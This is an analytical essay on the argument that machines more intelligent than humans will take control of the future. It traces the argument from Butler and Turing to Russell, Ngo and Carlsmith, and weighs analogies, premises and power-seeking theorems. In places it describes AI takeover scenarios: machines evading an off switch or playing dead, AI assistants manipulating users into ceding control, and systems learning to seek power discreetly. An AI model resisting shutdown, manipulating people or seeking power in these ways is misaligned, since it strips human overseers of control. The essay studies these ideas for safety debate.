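# Intelligence and control: the argument that smarter machines will take over the steering of the future from humans

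## The argument and its history

The steering-wheel argument is that humans direct events on Earth because they are the most intelligent species, so machines that surpass them in intelligence will come to direct events instead. The image comes from the publisher's description of Stuart Armstrong's *Smarter Than Us* (2014), a short book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of advanced AI. The description begins, "Humans steer the future not because we're the strongest or fastest species", and credits human "cognitive advances" instead. Once AI systems pass people in this respect, it continues, "we'll be handing them the steering wheel".

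Armstrong, a mathematician then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was writing against the view of AI danger that most people had from films, in which the threat is a large armed robot. The chapter "Strength versus Intelligence" argues that humans, who have no armour plating or venom, got where they are through their brains. Armstrong includes social and cultural intelligence in this, along with technological intelligence. If humans owe much of their dominance to cooperating and learning from one another, then a machine that is only a superb engineer has not clearly overtaken them in the abilities that mattered.

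The image of steering also leaves open whether humans hand over control deliberately or machines take it from them. Writers before and after Armstrong have imagined both, and in at least one version nobody notices the change.

### Intelligence, capability, power and control

*Intelligence* here means the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which is much broader than book learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), often hear the objection that charismatic politicians and pop stars run the world and nerds don't. They agree with the observation, but in *Isn't intelligence overrated?*, on the book's website, they answer that they mean "the property that separates humans from mice", and on that scale the politician and the physicist are roughly level. However, the more of what makes humans successful the word covers,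 the closer "humans rule because they are intelligent" comes to being true by definition, and the less anyone can learn from it about a particular machine.

*Capability* is narrower. It means what a system can do at a given task or range of tasks, whether or not anyone lets it. In AI Impacts' online encyclopedia entry *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, Katja Grace and two co-authors point out that a calculator is better than every human at sums but doesn't dominate anyone. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future.

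*Power* is the combined means to change the world: resources, legal authority, allies, weapons, information and skill. A person can have plenty of intelligence and very little power, as a brilliant prisoner does, or the reverse, as a dull heir may.

*Control of the future* is the ability to settle which outcomes come about when others want different ones. AI Impacts gives land use as an example. When people and other animals want the same land for different things, people tend to get what they want. Control doesn't require a plan, or even attention. A town that drains a marsh for housing determines what happens to the frogs there, even if nobody considered them.

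The argument starts from intelligence and ends at control, and it needs capability and power to get from one to the other.

### Butler, Turing and Good

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, published a letter in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. The letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, appeared less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, with the lever as common ancestor and the pocket watch as a small, refined descendant of thirteenth-century clocks. He asks what creature will follow man "in the supremacy of the earth" and answers that people are building it themselves, by giving machines, day by day, a self-regulating power "which will be to them what intellect has been to the human race". The letter already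 links intellect to supremacy, though Butler doesn't argue for the link.

Butler's machines gain control without fighting anyone, as people come to depend on them and more people each day spend their working lives tending them. The machines will keep people roughly as people keep horses and dogs, and will treat them well, because machines need people to build, feed and repair them until they can reproduce on their own. Butler ends by calling for the destruction of every machine without exception, and adds that anyone who objects that this is impossible has proved that human servitude has begun. It's hard to know how seriously Butler meant any of this. But the mechanism he describes doesn't require intelligent machines, because people can lose the ability to do without a machine before anybody has decided to obey it. Most later versions of the argument leave this mechanism out.

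Alan Turing reached Butler's conclusion by arguing from the machines' mental powers, whereas Butler had relied mostly on human habit. Turing's *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951) was a talk for *The '51 Society*, a BBC radio programme from Manchester. He expected that once machines could think at all, they would outstrip human powers before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. At some stage, therefore, people would have to expect machines "to take control", and Turing cited *Erewhon*, the 1872 novel in which Butler had reworked the letter. In another talk, Turing admitted that nobody yet knew how to program a computer to behave like a brain, but he thought somebody probably would find out.

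I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave a reason to expect the gap in intelligence to be enormous. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined such a machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could presumably design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

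This condition is strange because it makes human control depend on advice from the machine that humans are supposed to control. Yet Good was not pessimistic about building it. The paper begins with the claim that the survival of man depends on constructing such a machine early. Good also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the end of the twentieth century, but none did. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and concluded, as Good had not, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees.

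### Chimpanzees, gorillas and a second species

Since then, writers have usually made the argument by comparing humans with other animals, although their wording differs in important ways.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why we need friendly AI*, call humans "the most intelligent agents on Earth, the ones steering the future", and say that this will not always be so. Armstrong's book from the same year gives the same picture, probably not by coincidence, since Luke Muehlhauser ran the institute that published it. Muehlhauser and Bostrom treat the loss of this role as settled, and ask what will happen to people afterwards and how to prepare.

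Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, used the comparison to answer the common objection that someone could always switch off a machine that got out of control. In a 2015 talk quoted by AI Impacts, he asked why the chimpanzees or the Neanderthals had never flicked the off switch to humanity, since "they certainly had reasons". Humans do have an off switch, which Bostrom indicated by pretending to choke, but they are also intelligent adversaries who can anticipate threats and plan around them. A superintelligence, meaning a system far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, would be much better at that than humans are.

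This version of the argument describes a contest for control rather than a voluntary handover, and it assumes that the machine has some aim which being switched off would frustrate. The comparison is also a bit unfair to people, because they build the machines and can fit an off switch in advance, which chimpanzees could never do. Transpolitica's essay *The Control Problem* gives some reasons why a switch might not be enough. No single switch turns off Google's search engine or Bitcoin, because such systems run on many computers with many power supplies. A machine might also play dead. Cutting off electricity widely enough to be sure would stop transport, hospitals and food production as well, so people would resist doing it. This last difficulty comes from people's dependence on machines, as Butler argued, and would arise even if the machine were not cunning.

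Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took the rivalry between people and machines for granted. He wrote that two species will come into conflict if each wants to be the dominant one, so a merger of people and machines is probably the best case.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, compares humanity's position to that of gorillas. About ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to humans, and gorillas now have, in Russell's words, "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". His *gorilla problem* is the question of whether humans can keep their supremacy and their autonomy in a world that includes machines of substantially greater intelligence. Russell spends much of the book on how to design machines so that the answer is yes. Humans could lose supremacy without losing all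 their autonomy. A people can lose control of world affairs and still run most of their own lives, which is roughly the position of a small country beside a large one.

Before quoting Russell's passage at length, Transpolitica asks how humans avoid being overwhelmed by gorillas, elephants and tigers, all of which are stronger. The essay's answers are technology (spears, tranquilliser guns, enclosures), strength of numbers, and raw cunning. Of these, only cunning clearly depends on whether one human is cleverer than one gorilla.

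In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo called this line of reasoning the *second species argument*, set it out as a list of premises, and made it more precise in two ways. His version requires machines to become more capable than people only at the types of task by which people maintain and exert control, not at everything. It also makes the danger conditional. If the machines don't want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth and lose the ability to create a worthwhile future. One can therefore accept all the claims about intelligence and still reject the conclusion by denying that the machines will be disobedient.

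Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written at length on AI risk, uses the argument when he has room for only two sentences. His shortest version is "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He also says that it is "very far from airtight logic" and calls it an intuition pump, a philosopher's term for a story that makes a conclusion feel natural without proving it.

### The argument in current debate

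Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, makes the argument by asking how many examples people know of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. In a BBC radio interview in December 2024, he offered only one, a baby controlling its mother. This version of the argument relies on the lack of precedents rather than on evolution, so it is only as strong as the search for counterexamples has been thorough.

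Yudkowsky and Soares treat steering as part of intelligence, which they divide into predicting the world and steering it towards some outcomes over others. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present methods, everyone will die. This goes much further than the claim that machines will take control of the future from humans, and it doesn't follow from that claim alone. It also depends on what the machine would steer towards, and they argue that present methods give developers no reliable way to choose a machine's aims.

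Governments also talk about human control, sometimes in a much narrower sense. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But if the argument that smarter machines will take control is right, protecting individual decisions like this one won't be enough, because a smarter party can shape the information and options that reach whoever decides.

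*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) gives a rough measure of how often people who discuss AI risk in public rest their case on intelligence alone. It draws on 463 episodes, from 2018 to April 2025, of the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show on which many AI researchers and executives have appeared. Two language models, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, separately broke summaries of what each guest had said about AI into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and the premises that lead to it, including unstated ones. A third model, GPT-4.1, compared the two results and produced a final version. Truong and colleagues then paired optimistic chains with pessimistic ones and had the models find the earliest premise on which the two sides disagree.

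On existential risk, that premise was most often about cause and effect, in 37 percent of disagreeing pairs. Moral premises accounted for about 1 percent. A revision dated September 2026 draws on more conclusions (87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic, up from 26 and 43) and puts causes at 40 percent and value judgements at 11 percent. The finding about causes held up, but the finding that values hardly matter now looks much weaker.

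The revision also contains a catalogue of the causal stories behind the chains. Some of the entries, lightly reworded:

| Line of reasoning | Side | Chains | Speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misaligned superintelligence eliminates humanity | Pessimistic | 14 | 12 |
| Runaway technology outpaces human control | Pessimistic | 11 | 10 |
| Self-improving AI escapes human control | Pessimistic | 10 | 10 |
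| AI makes humans obsolete and succeeds them | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| An intelligence gap makes AI uncontrollable | Pessimistic | 6 | 4 |
| No credible near-term path to superintelligence | Optimistic | 10 | 10 |
| AI without evolved drives has no motive to threaten people | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| Control, not intelligence, determines the risk | Optimistic | 3 | 3 |

The "intelligence gap" entry is nearly a pure version of the steering-wheel argument. In it, AI surpasses human-level intelligence. A vastly more intelligent entity can model, predict and exploit less intelligent ones, so humans cannot control it, negotiate with it or contest what it does. This imbalance of power leaves them open to manipulation and catastrophe. The entry accounts for six of the 115 pessimistic chains in the catalogue (about 5%), and Butler's story of machines as successors appears slightly more often.

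The speakers were all guests on one podcast, and language models decided what counted as a separate story, so small differences in the counts mean little. Four guests argued from the gap in intelligence without saying what aims the AI systems would have, but that count understates how many rely on the premise. The most common pessimistic story, about misaligned superintelligence ("misaligned" means pursuing aims that its makers or users did not intend), also starts from AI systems that have become vastly more capable than people. Truong and colleagues count it separately because the twelve guests who told it went on to say what aims such systems would have.

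## The premises and the steps between them

People who argue from the gap in intelligence alone, as some of the podcast guests did, leave most of their reasoning unstated. AI Impacts sets out more of it. In its version, humans prevail over other animals because they are more cognitively capable. Therefore, if another "species" appears with superior cognitive abilities, humans will lose control of the future, and the future will lose most of its value. The final premise is that AI will be that species.

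The word "therefore" covers a lot of ground here. It carries a fact about humans and animals over to machines and humans, and the same sentence turns a loss of control into a disaster. This version also leaves out what the machines would be trying to do. Separating the claims gives a longer list:

1. When humans and other animals want different things, humans usually get their way. (A fact about the past and present.)
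2. The main reason is that humans have greater cognitive abilities. (A causal explanation of that fact.)
3. Greater cognitive abilities would give machines control over humans, as they gave humans control over other animals. (The step by analogy.)
4. AI systems will surpass humans in those abilities. (A prediction.)
5. Those systems will pursue aims that conflict with what people want. (A prediction.)
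6. So humans will lose control of the future. (The conclusion.)
7. A future outside human control will lose most of its value. (A further prediction, mixed with a value judgement.)

Few people dispute that humans usually get their way, but they disagree about why. The main alternative to individual brainpower as an explanation is the knowledge and tools that people accumulate over generations. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) uses evolutionary evidence against a related assumption, that general intelligence is obviously valuable, since it has also brought the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. This is a weak objection to the claim about control, because a species could win every contest with other animals and then destroy itself.

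The last claim on the list could be false even if the rest are true. A young child, for example, controls very little but may still do well if the parents are good. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (AI Impacts, 2024) gives a shorter version of the argument, which leaves this claim out of its summary and concludes only that AI will dominate humans. It also credits human dominance to "cognitive and coordination abilities". Adding coordination makes the claim about the past easier to believe, but machines would then have to surpass people at working together as well as at thinking.

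### Taking control and handing it over

The list describes a more able party that gets its way against opposition. People might also give up control voluntarily, because the machine makes better decisions than they do. AI Impacts calls this "loss of control via inferiority" and treats it as a separate argument.

AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* (2024) has five steps. AI systems become much more competent than humans at making decisions. People therefore give them most decisions in which competence matters. AI systems also manipulate their way into decisions nobody meant to give them. Once AI systems make most decisions, humans have lost control of the future. A future that humans don't control will be bad by human values.

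The step about manipulation belongs with taking control, and the shorter version drops it. Without that step, the argument doesn't require a machine with goals or the comparison with gorillas, who didn't choose to give humans control. AI Impacts notes that the machine might not even have to think better than people if it is cheaper or faster. A bank could let a program approve loans because the program costs a hundredth as much as a loan officer and makes only slightly more mistakes.

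However, people who hand over decisions lose control only if they become unable to judge the results or take the decisions back. People already own software that is far better than they are at its job, and AI Impacts objects that this software doesn't generally seem to disempower them, even though it makes many "decisions" while carrying out their wishes. A driver who obeys a navigation app still chooses the destination. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, wrote in 2014 that it becomes increasingly difficult for humans "to directly control what happens" when machines do nearly all productive work, including management, investment and the design of new machines. His claim is about direct control, which shareholders also lack over what happens in a company, though they can still sack the managers.

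Taking control is harder for a machine than being given it. The machine needs aims that conflict with people's, and enough of an advantage to overcome their head start in money, law, weapons and numbers. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises an international report, according to which loss of control may occur if AI systems develop abilities such as evading oversight and carrying out long-term plans. A finance director can put a machine in charge of a budget even if it has neither ability.

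| Claim | If machines take control | If people hand it over |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humans dominate other animals because of their cognitive abilities | Evidence that ability wins contests | Not needed |
| AI surpasses humans | Needed, for the abilities that win contests | Needed only decision by decision; lower cost or higher speed may be enough |
| AI has aims that conflict with people's | Needed | Not needed |
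| People resist and fail | Needed | Not needed |
| People cannot take decisions back | Follows if the machine wins | Needed |

The two can also happen together. Richard Ngo suggested in 2024 that AI personal assistants could manipulate their users and feed them biased information while being given more and more important tasks, until the systems effectively controlled large corporations. The users would hand over each task willingly, but on the basis of false information. The essay *Keep the Future Human* covers both possibilities in its warning that "we will lose (or cede) control" to powerful AI. Control can also be lost gradually, so *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) analyses loss of control as a matter of degree.

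### The comparison with gorillas as an argument from analogy

An argument from analogy starts from two things that are alike in some respects and concludes that they are probably alike in another. In a review of Paul Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that such arguments are much weaker than deductive or statistical ones, so people typically use them on subjects they don't yet understand well enough for anything better. Machines more capable than humans are one such subject.

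Counting likenesses is a poor way to judge an analogy. Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives the example of Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that the other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis as Earth does, and that several have moons. Reid concluded that it was "not unreasonable" to think that they too had living creatures, but nobody knew whether having a moon had anything to do with having life. Bartha therefore proposes two conditions. First, in the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the known likenesses and the feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, so the two cases must not differ in a way that would break it.

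The philosopher Mary Hesse had earlier required the connection to be causal. This seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembled laboratory electricity, and predicted from them that metal points would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no cause linking those similarities to the attraction. But Franklin also wrote "Let the experiment be made", and an experiment to settle whether superintelligent machines would take over could itself lead to a takeover.

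In the comparison between humans and gorillas, the known likeness is that one party is much more able than the other, and the further feature is control. The connection between them is stronger than in Reid's analogy, because planning, toolmaking and cooperation plausibly helped to cause human dominance, whereas Reid's moons were merely present. But the comparison rests on a single case. Aristotle analysed arguments like this as a generalisation from an example followed by a deduction. Here, the example is that humans were the most intelligent species and gained control. The generalisation is that whatever is most intelligent gains control, and the deduction is that AI will gain control once it is the most intelligent. The deduction is valid, but the same example fits other generalisations equally well, such as that control goes to the most intelligent species that nobody owns, or to the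 most intelligent one that fights for its own survival. One way to choose between these generalisations is to compare other animals with each other, such as elephants with beetles.

Katja Grace makes a related distinction in AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* (2022), using two imaginary people, Charlotte and David. One theory is that if Charlotte starts with more control than David, her share will tend to grow. Another is that if Charlotte is more intelligent, she will end up with the larger share even if David starts with more control. Grace finds both questionable. The steering-wheel argument needs the second theory, with humans in David's position because they start out owning everything. The history of humans and gorillas only partly supports this theory. Our ancestors began with no special control over the world, but the gorillas' ancestors had none either, so the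 more intelligent species did not have to take control from one that already had it.

The most obvious difference between the cases is that people build, train and own AI systems, whereas gorillas did not design humans or choose their aims. Whether this breaks the analogy depends on how well the design works. If developers can reliably give a machine the aims they intend, the comparison gives little reason to expect machines to seize control. If training often leaves machines with other aims, the analogy still holds, even though people had a chance to shape those aims.

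Ownership raises a similar difficulty. Grace thinks it plausible that people will own and run AI systems, and that the systems generally won't be paid. A machine could then do a lot of valuable work without accumulating any resources. This protects people as long as owners can enforce their ownership, but if the argument is right, they may not be able to.

Other differences favour the machines. Early humans had to work everything out for themselves, while AI systems start with much of what people have written. Humans may also come to depend on AI systems to run their banks and power stations, whereas gorillas have never depended on humans in this way.

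Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher quoted by AI Impacts, offers a comparison in which the weaker party does the choosing. An eight-year-old boy inherits a trillion-dollar company, has no adult he can trust, and must hire someone to run it until he grows up. Many adults apply, and he can't tell from interviews, work trials or references who has his interests at heart and who is just good at appearing reasonable. The comparison addresses the objection about ownership, because the boy owns everything, but it addresses the objection about design less well, because he has to pick from finished adults, whereas developers shape an AI system from the beginning. The story is also invented, so it illustrates a difficulty but isn't evidence of how often it occurs. AI Impacts illustrates the argument about handing over control with the coronation of a real child monarch, Henry VI of England, who held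 official power long before he was competent to use it.

### Whether intelligence is one scale

The prediction that AI will surpass humans requires a set of abilities on which to compare them. Calculators already outperform humans at arithmetic, so that ability alone isn't enough. The set has to be larger, and the term "cognitive abilities" doesn't specify what it includes.

Some writers avoid the question by putting everything on one scale. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes an AI with the equivalent of an IQ above 1,000, a million times human problem-solving capacity, beside which humans become "computationally irrelevant". An IQ of 1,000 has no clear meaning, because IQ tests rank people against other people. The average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so a score of 1,000 would be 60 standard deviations above average, which no one could measure in any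 population. The paper also acknowledges that IQ leaves out other forms of intelligence, even among humans.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that no such scale exists, or at least none that isn't arbitrary. They too define intelligence by the goals a system can achieve and the environments it can handle, but there are a great many of both, and no correct way to weight them. One formula might give a system an intelligence of 3.56, and another about as reasonable would give a very different figure. The choice of tasks also tends to favor humans, who are good at language but can't detect electrical fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

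Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who build on work by the philosopher Susan Schneider, therefore expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some things and worse than people at others, sometimes within the same subject. On this view, a bizarre mistake that no human would make doesn't by itself show that a system lacks great general ability, just as optical illusions don't show that humans lack it. A superb score on one type of task, such as an IQ test, also doesn't show that the system can do much else. They also point out that an exponential curve of rising intelligence, as in many accounts of an intelligence explosion, makes sense only if intelligence is a single quantity that can be plotted.

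Superintelligence is still a meaningful idea despite this criticism, because a machine that was better than every human at every task would come out ahead however the tasks were weighted. The usual definition comes close to that, since it requires superiority at *nearly* every cognitive task. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's disagreement is partly about what will happen. They think an uneven mixture of strengths and weaknesses is much likelier than a machine that outperforms people at virtually everything, and that people will probably remain better at some things for as long as human minds and AI systems work differently.

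The question also arises about animals, and so about the argument's first claim. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) asks whether other species have the same kind of intelligence as humans but less of it, or are less intelligent in some more fundamental way. If humans gained control because they had a particular ability that other animals lacked, then the argument depends on whether machines surpass people in that ability, not on whether they are more intelligent overall.

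Ngo's version of the argument, in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), concerns only the tasks that keep humans in control. It can still hold even if people remain better than machines at many tasks that have no bearing on who is in charge. Dogs, for example, have a far better sense of smell than their owners, but this has never helped them take control.

This reply removes the need for a single scale, but someone still has to say which tasks matter. Persuasion, planning and weapons design are plausible candidates, and machines might surpass people at some of these years before others.

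### Multiplying the premises

Suppose an argument has five premises, and each has an 80 percent chance of being true if all the earlier ones are. The chance that the first two are both true is 64 percent, and the chance that all five are true is about 33 percent. Someone who finds each premise this likely should still think that at least one is probably false.

The result can easily be too low. It is the chance that all five premises are true, but humans might lose control in some other way. If there were a 20 percent chance of that whenever at least one premise was false, the total would be 46 percent. A critic can also lower the number by cutting the argument into smaller steps and doubting each of them a little. Ten steps at 80 percent give 11 percent. People also often forget to judge each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. It should be easier to believe that AI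 systems gain control in a world where they already surpass humans and have conflicting aims than it is today.

The 33 percent figure can also be too high. An argument may depend on a premise that nobody wrote down, and a missing premise with a 50 percent chance of being true would cut the figure to 16 percent. Small errors also compound when they all go in the same direction. If the right figure for each step were 60 percent, the result would be 8 percent, and if it were 90 percent, the result would be 59 percent. Simply adding up separate arguments doesn't correct for the other ways of losing control, because the arguments may overlap. AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often don't describe independent scenarios or use independent evidence.

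In the conclusion to *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo sets out four premises: (1) people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, (2) these systems will be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, (3) those goals will by default be misaligned, and (4) such agents would gain control of humanity's future. He ranks his confidence in each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, but doesn't give numerical estimates. He is most confident in the first, then the fourth, then the third, and least confident in the second, that the systems will be agents with large-scale goals. He also admits that he may have relied too much on treating AI systems like people, because human success came from a relentless drive to survive and thrive as well as from intelligence, and a machine might not have that drive.

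Ngo doesn't think people need to settle these doubts before acting. He borrows an example from Russell, in which people receive a message from space that aliens will land sometime in the next century. The message might be false and the aliens might be friendly, but it would still make sense to put a lot of effort into preparing.

Carlsmith uses aliens too, but notes that with AI "we get to build the aliens in question". His short version of the argument, in *Gentleness and the artificial Other* (Carlsmith 2024), has one premise: AI systems with general abilities would be like a second advanced species, more powerful than humans. The conclusion is "That's scary." He calls it an intuition pump and not a proof because it starts from the assumption that the machines have more power than people, which is most of what a proof would have to establish. When he has time, he adds that people won't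 be able to stop superintelligent systems whose goals conflict with human interests.

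## Objections from theory: motives, tools and institutions

Carlsmith's longer version requires machines whose goals conflict with human interests, and some critics doubt that intelligence would produce such goals. In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goal has to come from somewhere else: "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." He argues that people want to dominate rivals because natural selection, a competitive process, produced that desire along with human intelligence, and that engineers needn't build the desire into a machine. In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract in Popular Science from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker compares the worry that smarter machines will take control to a fear that jet planes, which fly better than eagles,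 will one day swoop down and carry off cattle.

Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist, and Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer then at Facebook, made the same case in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019), using other intelligent animals as examples. Female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups with no clear hierarchy, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Orangutans mostly live alone, and the females don't seek dominance. Males and females of one species are presumably about equally intelligent, so Zador and LeCun link the urge to dominate to testosterone rather than intelligence.

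These observations are about rank among members of the same species, whereas the people who cleared the gorillas' forests wanted the timber or the land. Matthew Butterick, in *Domination*, compares a dangerous AI to a tornado, which feels nothing about the houses it destroys. Pinker, Zador and LeCun are right that intelligence doesn't bring a lust for power, but the argument requires only that a machine have some reason to take control. The reason usually given is instrumental convergence.

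### A reason to seek control

Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek resources, keep running and avoid interference. Russell's example is a robot that someone sends to fetch coffee. The reasoning goes like this:

1. The robot's program has one goal, which is that the coffee arrives.
2. It picks a plan by predicting which one is most likely to achieve that.
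3. It can predict that if someone switches it off on the way, the coffee won't arrive.
4. A plan in which nobody can switch it off therefore scores a little higher than the same plan in which somebody can.
5. Nothing in steps 2 to 4 depends on coffee, so a robot with almost any other goal would reach the same result.

The same reasoning, which doesn't assume any fear of death, gives a robot sent to fetch coffee a reason to have money, in case the café charges, and to know the way. The robot also has a reason to keep its goal unchanged, because reprogramming it to fetch tea would stop it from getting the coffee just as switching it off would.

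In 2019, Russell answered Pinker and LeCun in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. LeCun had said that AI systems won't have self-preservation instincts unless people build them in. Russell replied that it makes no difference whether people build them in, because a machine will acquire such drives "as subgoals of any objective we do build in".

Russell also accepts Pinker's main premise, that goals are separate from intelligence, but uses it to argue against him. Intelligence doesn't by itself make a machine domineering, but it doesn't make it kind either, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a terrible one. Bostrom calls this the *orthogonality thesis*. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

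Pinker doesn't accept the second half of this. In the Popular Science extract, he argues that intelligence includes the ability to balance conflicting goals and to understand what a speaker means. He says a machine clever enough to rewire human brains would not be stupid enough to flood a town because someone had asked it to keep up the water level behind a dam. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly argues that a program able to subvert human society would have to understand the trouble it was causing. Russell answers that the program might understand this perfectly well, but would change its plan only if avoiding the trouble was among its goals.

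On this point Russell has the better argument, but his conclusion is too broad, because "any objective" includes many modest ones. Katja Grace of AI Impacts points out that someone who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time raising money to invest in better chess-playing. Similarly, the coffee robot might lock a door behind it, but it has no use for a ten-year plan. Grace also imagines a range of thermostats. The simplest turns the heat up and down, a cleverer one also opens the windows, and the most extreme buys research, influences the surrounding culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at 68 degrees. A company could sell many clever thermostats without ever making the most extreme kind. Steps 2 to 4 apply fully only to a machine that searches widely for ways to reach its goal and uses every good one it finds.

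### What the theorems prove

In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing. They defined the power of a situation as, roughly, how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many different goals it might have:

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(s) − R(s)]

V(s) is the total reward the best plan would earn starting from situation s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s, which they subtract because power concerns the future. E is the average over possible goals, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. They proved that situations with more options have at least as much power under most goals, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice.

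A simple example shows why the result holds. Suppose a robot can end up in the left room, in the right room or switched off, and it values one of these outcomes at 3, another at 2 and the last at 1. There are six ways to assign the values. Being switched off has the value 3 in two of them, so the robot does better to stay on in the other four. With nine rooms, it would do better to stay on in nine cases out of ten.

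The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three claims that writers on AI takeover often treat as one. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals. The second is that agents will therefore pursue power, and the third is that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad argues that the case for takeover needs the third claim, and that the first falls well short of proving it. He is sure that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Anyone defending the third claim has to show that AI systems will lack similar concerns.

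Thorstad also objects to the counting. Suppose a man can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. If those values were shuffled at random, a crime would get the highest value three times out of four. It doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a criminal, because raising a child doesn't involve shuffling values at random. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that share without making him more dangerous.

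His other example replaces the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep, which the robot can move around in but never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rooms, so by Turner's theorem most goals favour going there, and engineers would have an easy way to make AI harmless. If that seems wrong because a clever machine would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what the machine would do, and the result about being switched off is also in doubt.

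This is a convincing objection to reading the theorem as a forecast, but it leaves open how closely the training of an AI system resembles a good upbringing. Thorstad thinks the resemblance is fairly close. He asked GPT-4o, by then far from the best language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Then he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, as the machine does in one of Russell's stories. The model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. But an answer in a chat shows only that the model can give the right answer, which Russell wouldn't deny. The conduct of agents in real use is better evidence. Thorstad also discusses a system that learned in training to collect keys and open chests with them. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. He replies that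 such cases are mild and mostly involve very simple systems.

Developers could also try to train systems not to seek power. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), which Ngo co-wrote, warns that seeking power often leads to results that people reward, so developers who punish it whenever they notice it may end up rewarding systems that do it discreetly.

Christian Tarsney, also a philosopher, partly defends the claim against an earlier version of Thorstad's criticism in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). He proves that power is a convergent goal in several precise senses, but that two options can't always be ranked by how much power they give, because the ranking can depend on what the agent wants. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With option A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and leave the other three equally likely. With option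 B, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, which leaves each of the others at 1/6. An agent that likes only one outcome gets it with probability 1/3 under A and 1/2 under B, so it takes B. An agent that dislikes only one outcome can avoid it for certain under A but only with probability 5/6 under B, so it takes A.

The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome at will. An agent that chooses by expected results can't be in a better situation than that, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. So Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence predicts little about AI systems in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and nobody can hope to get much of it. He thinks it predicts more if some system has a good chance of getting nearly all of it. He doesn't claim that developers will produce machines with anything like random goals.

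If the temptation to take control grows with the chance of success, both sides have a problem. Weak systems have no such chance, so their good behaviour is poor evidence about strong ones. But the step from intelligence to control then assumes that the machine is already strong enough to win, which is part of what the steering-wheel argument was supposed to establish.

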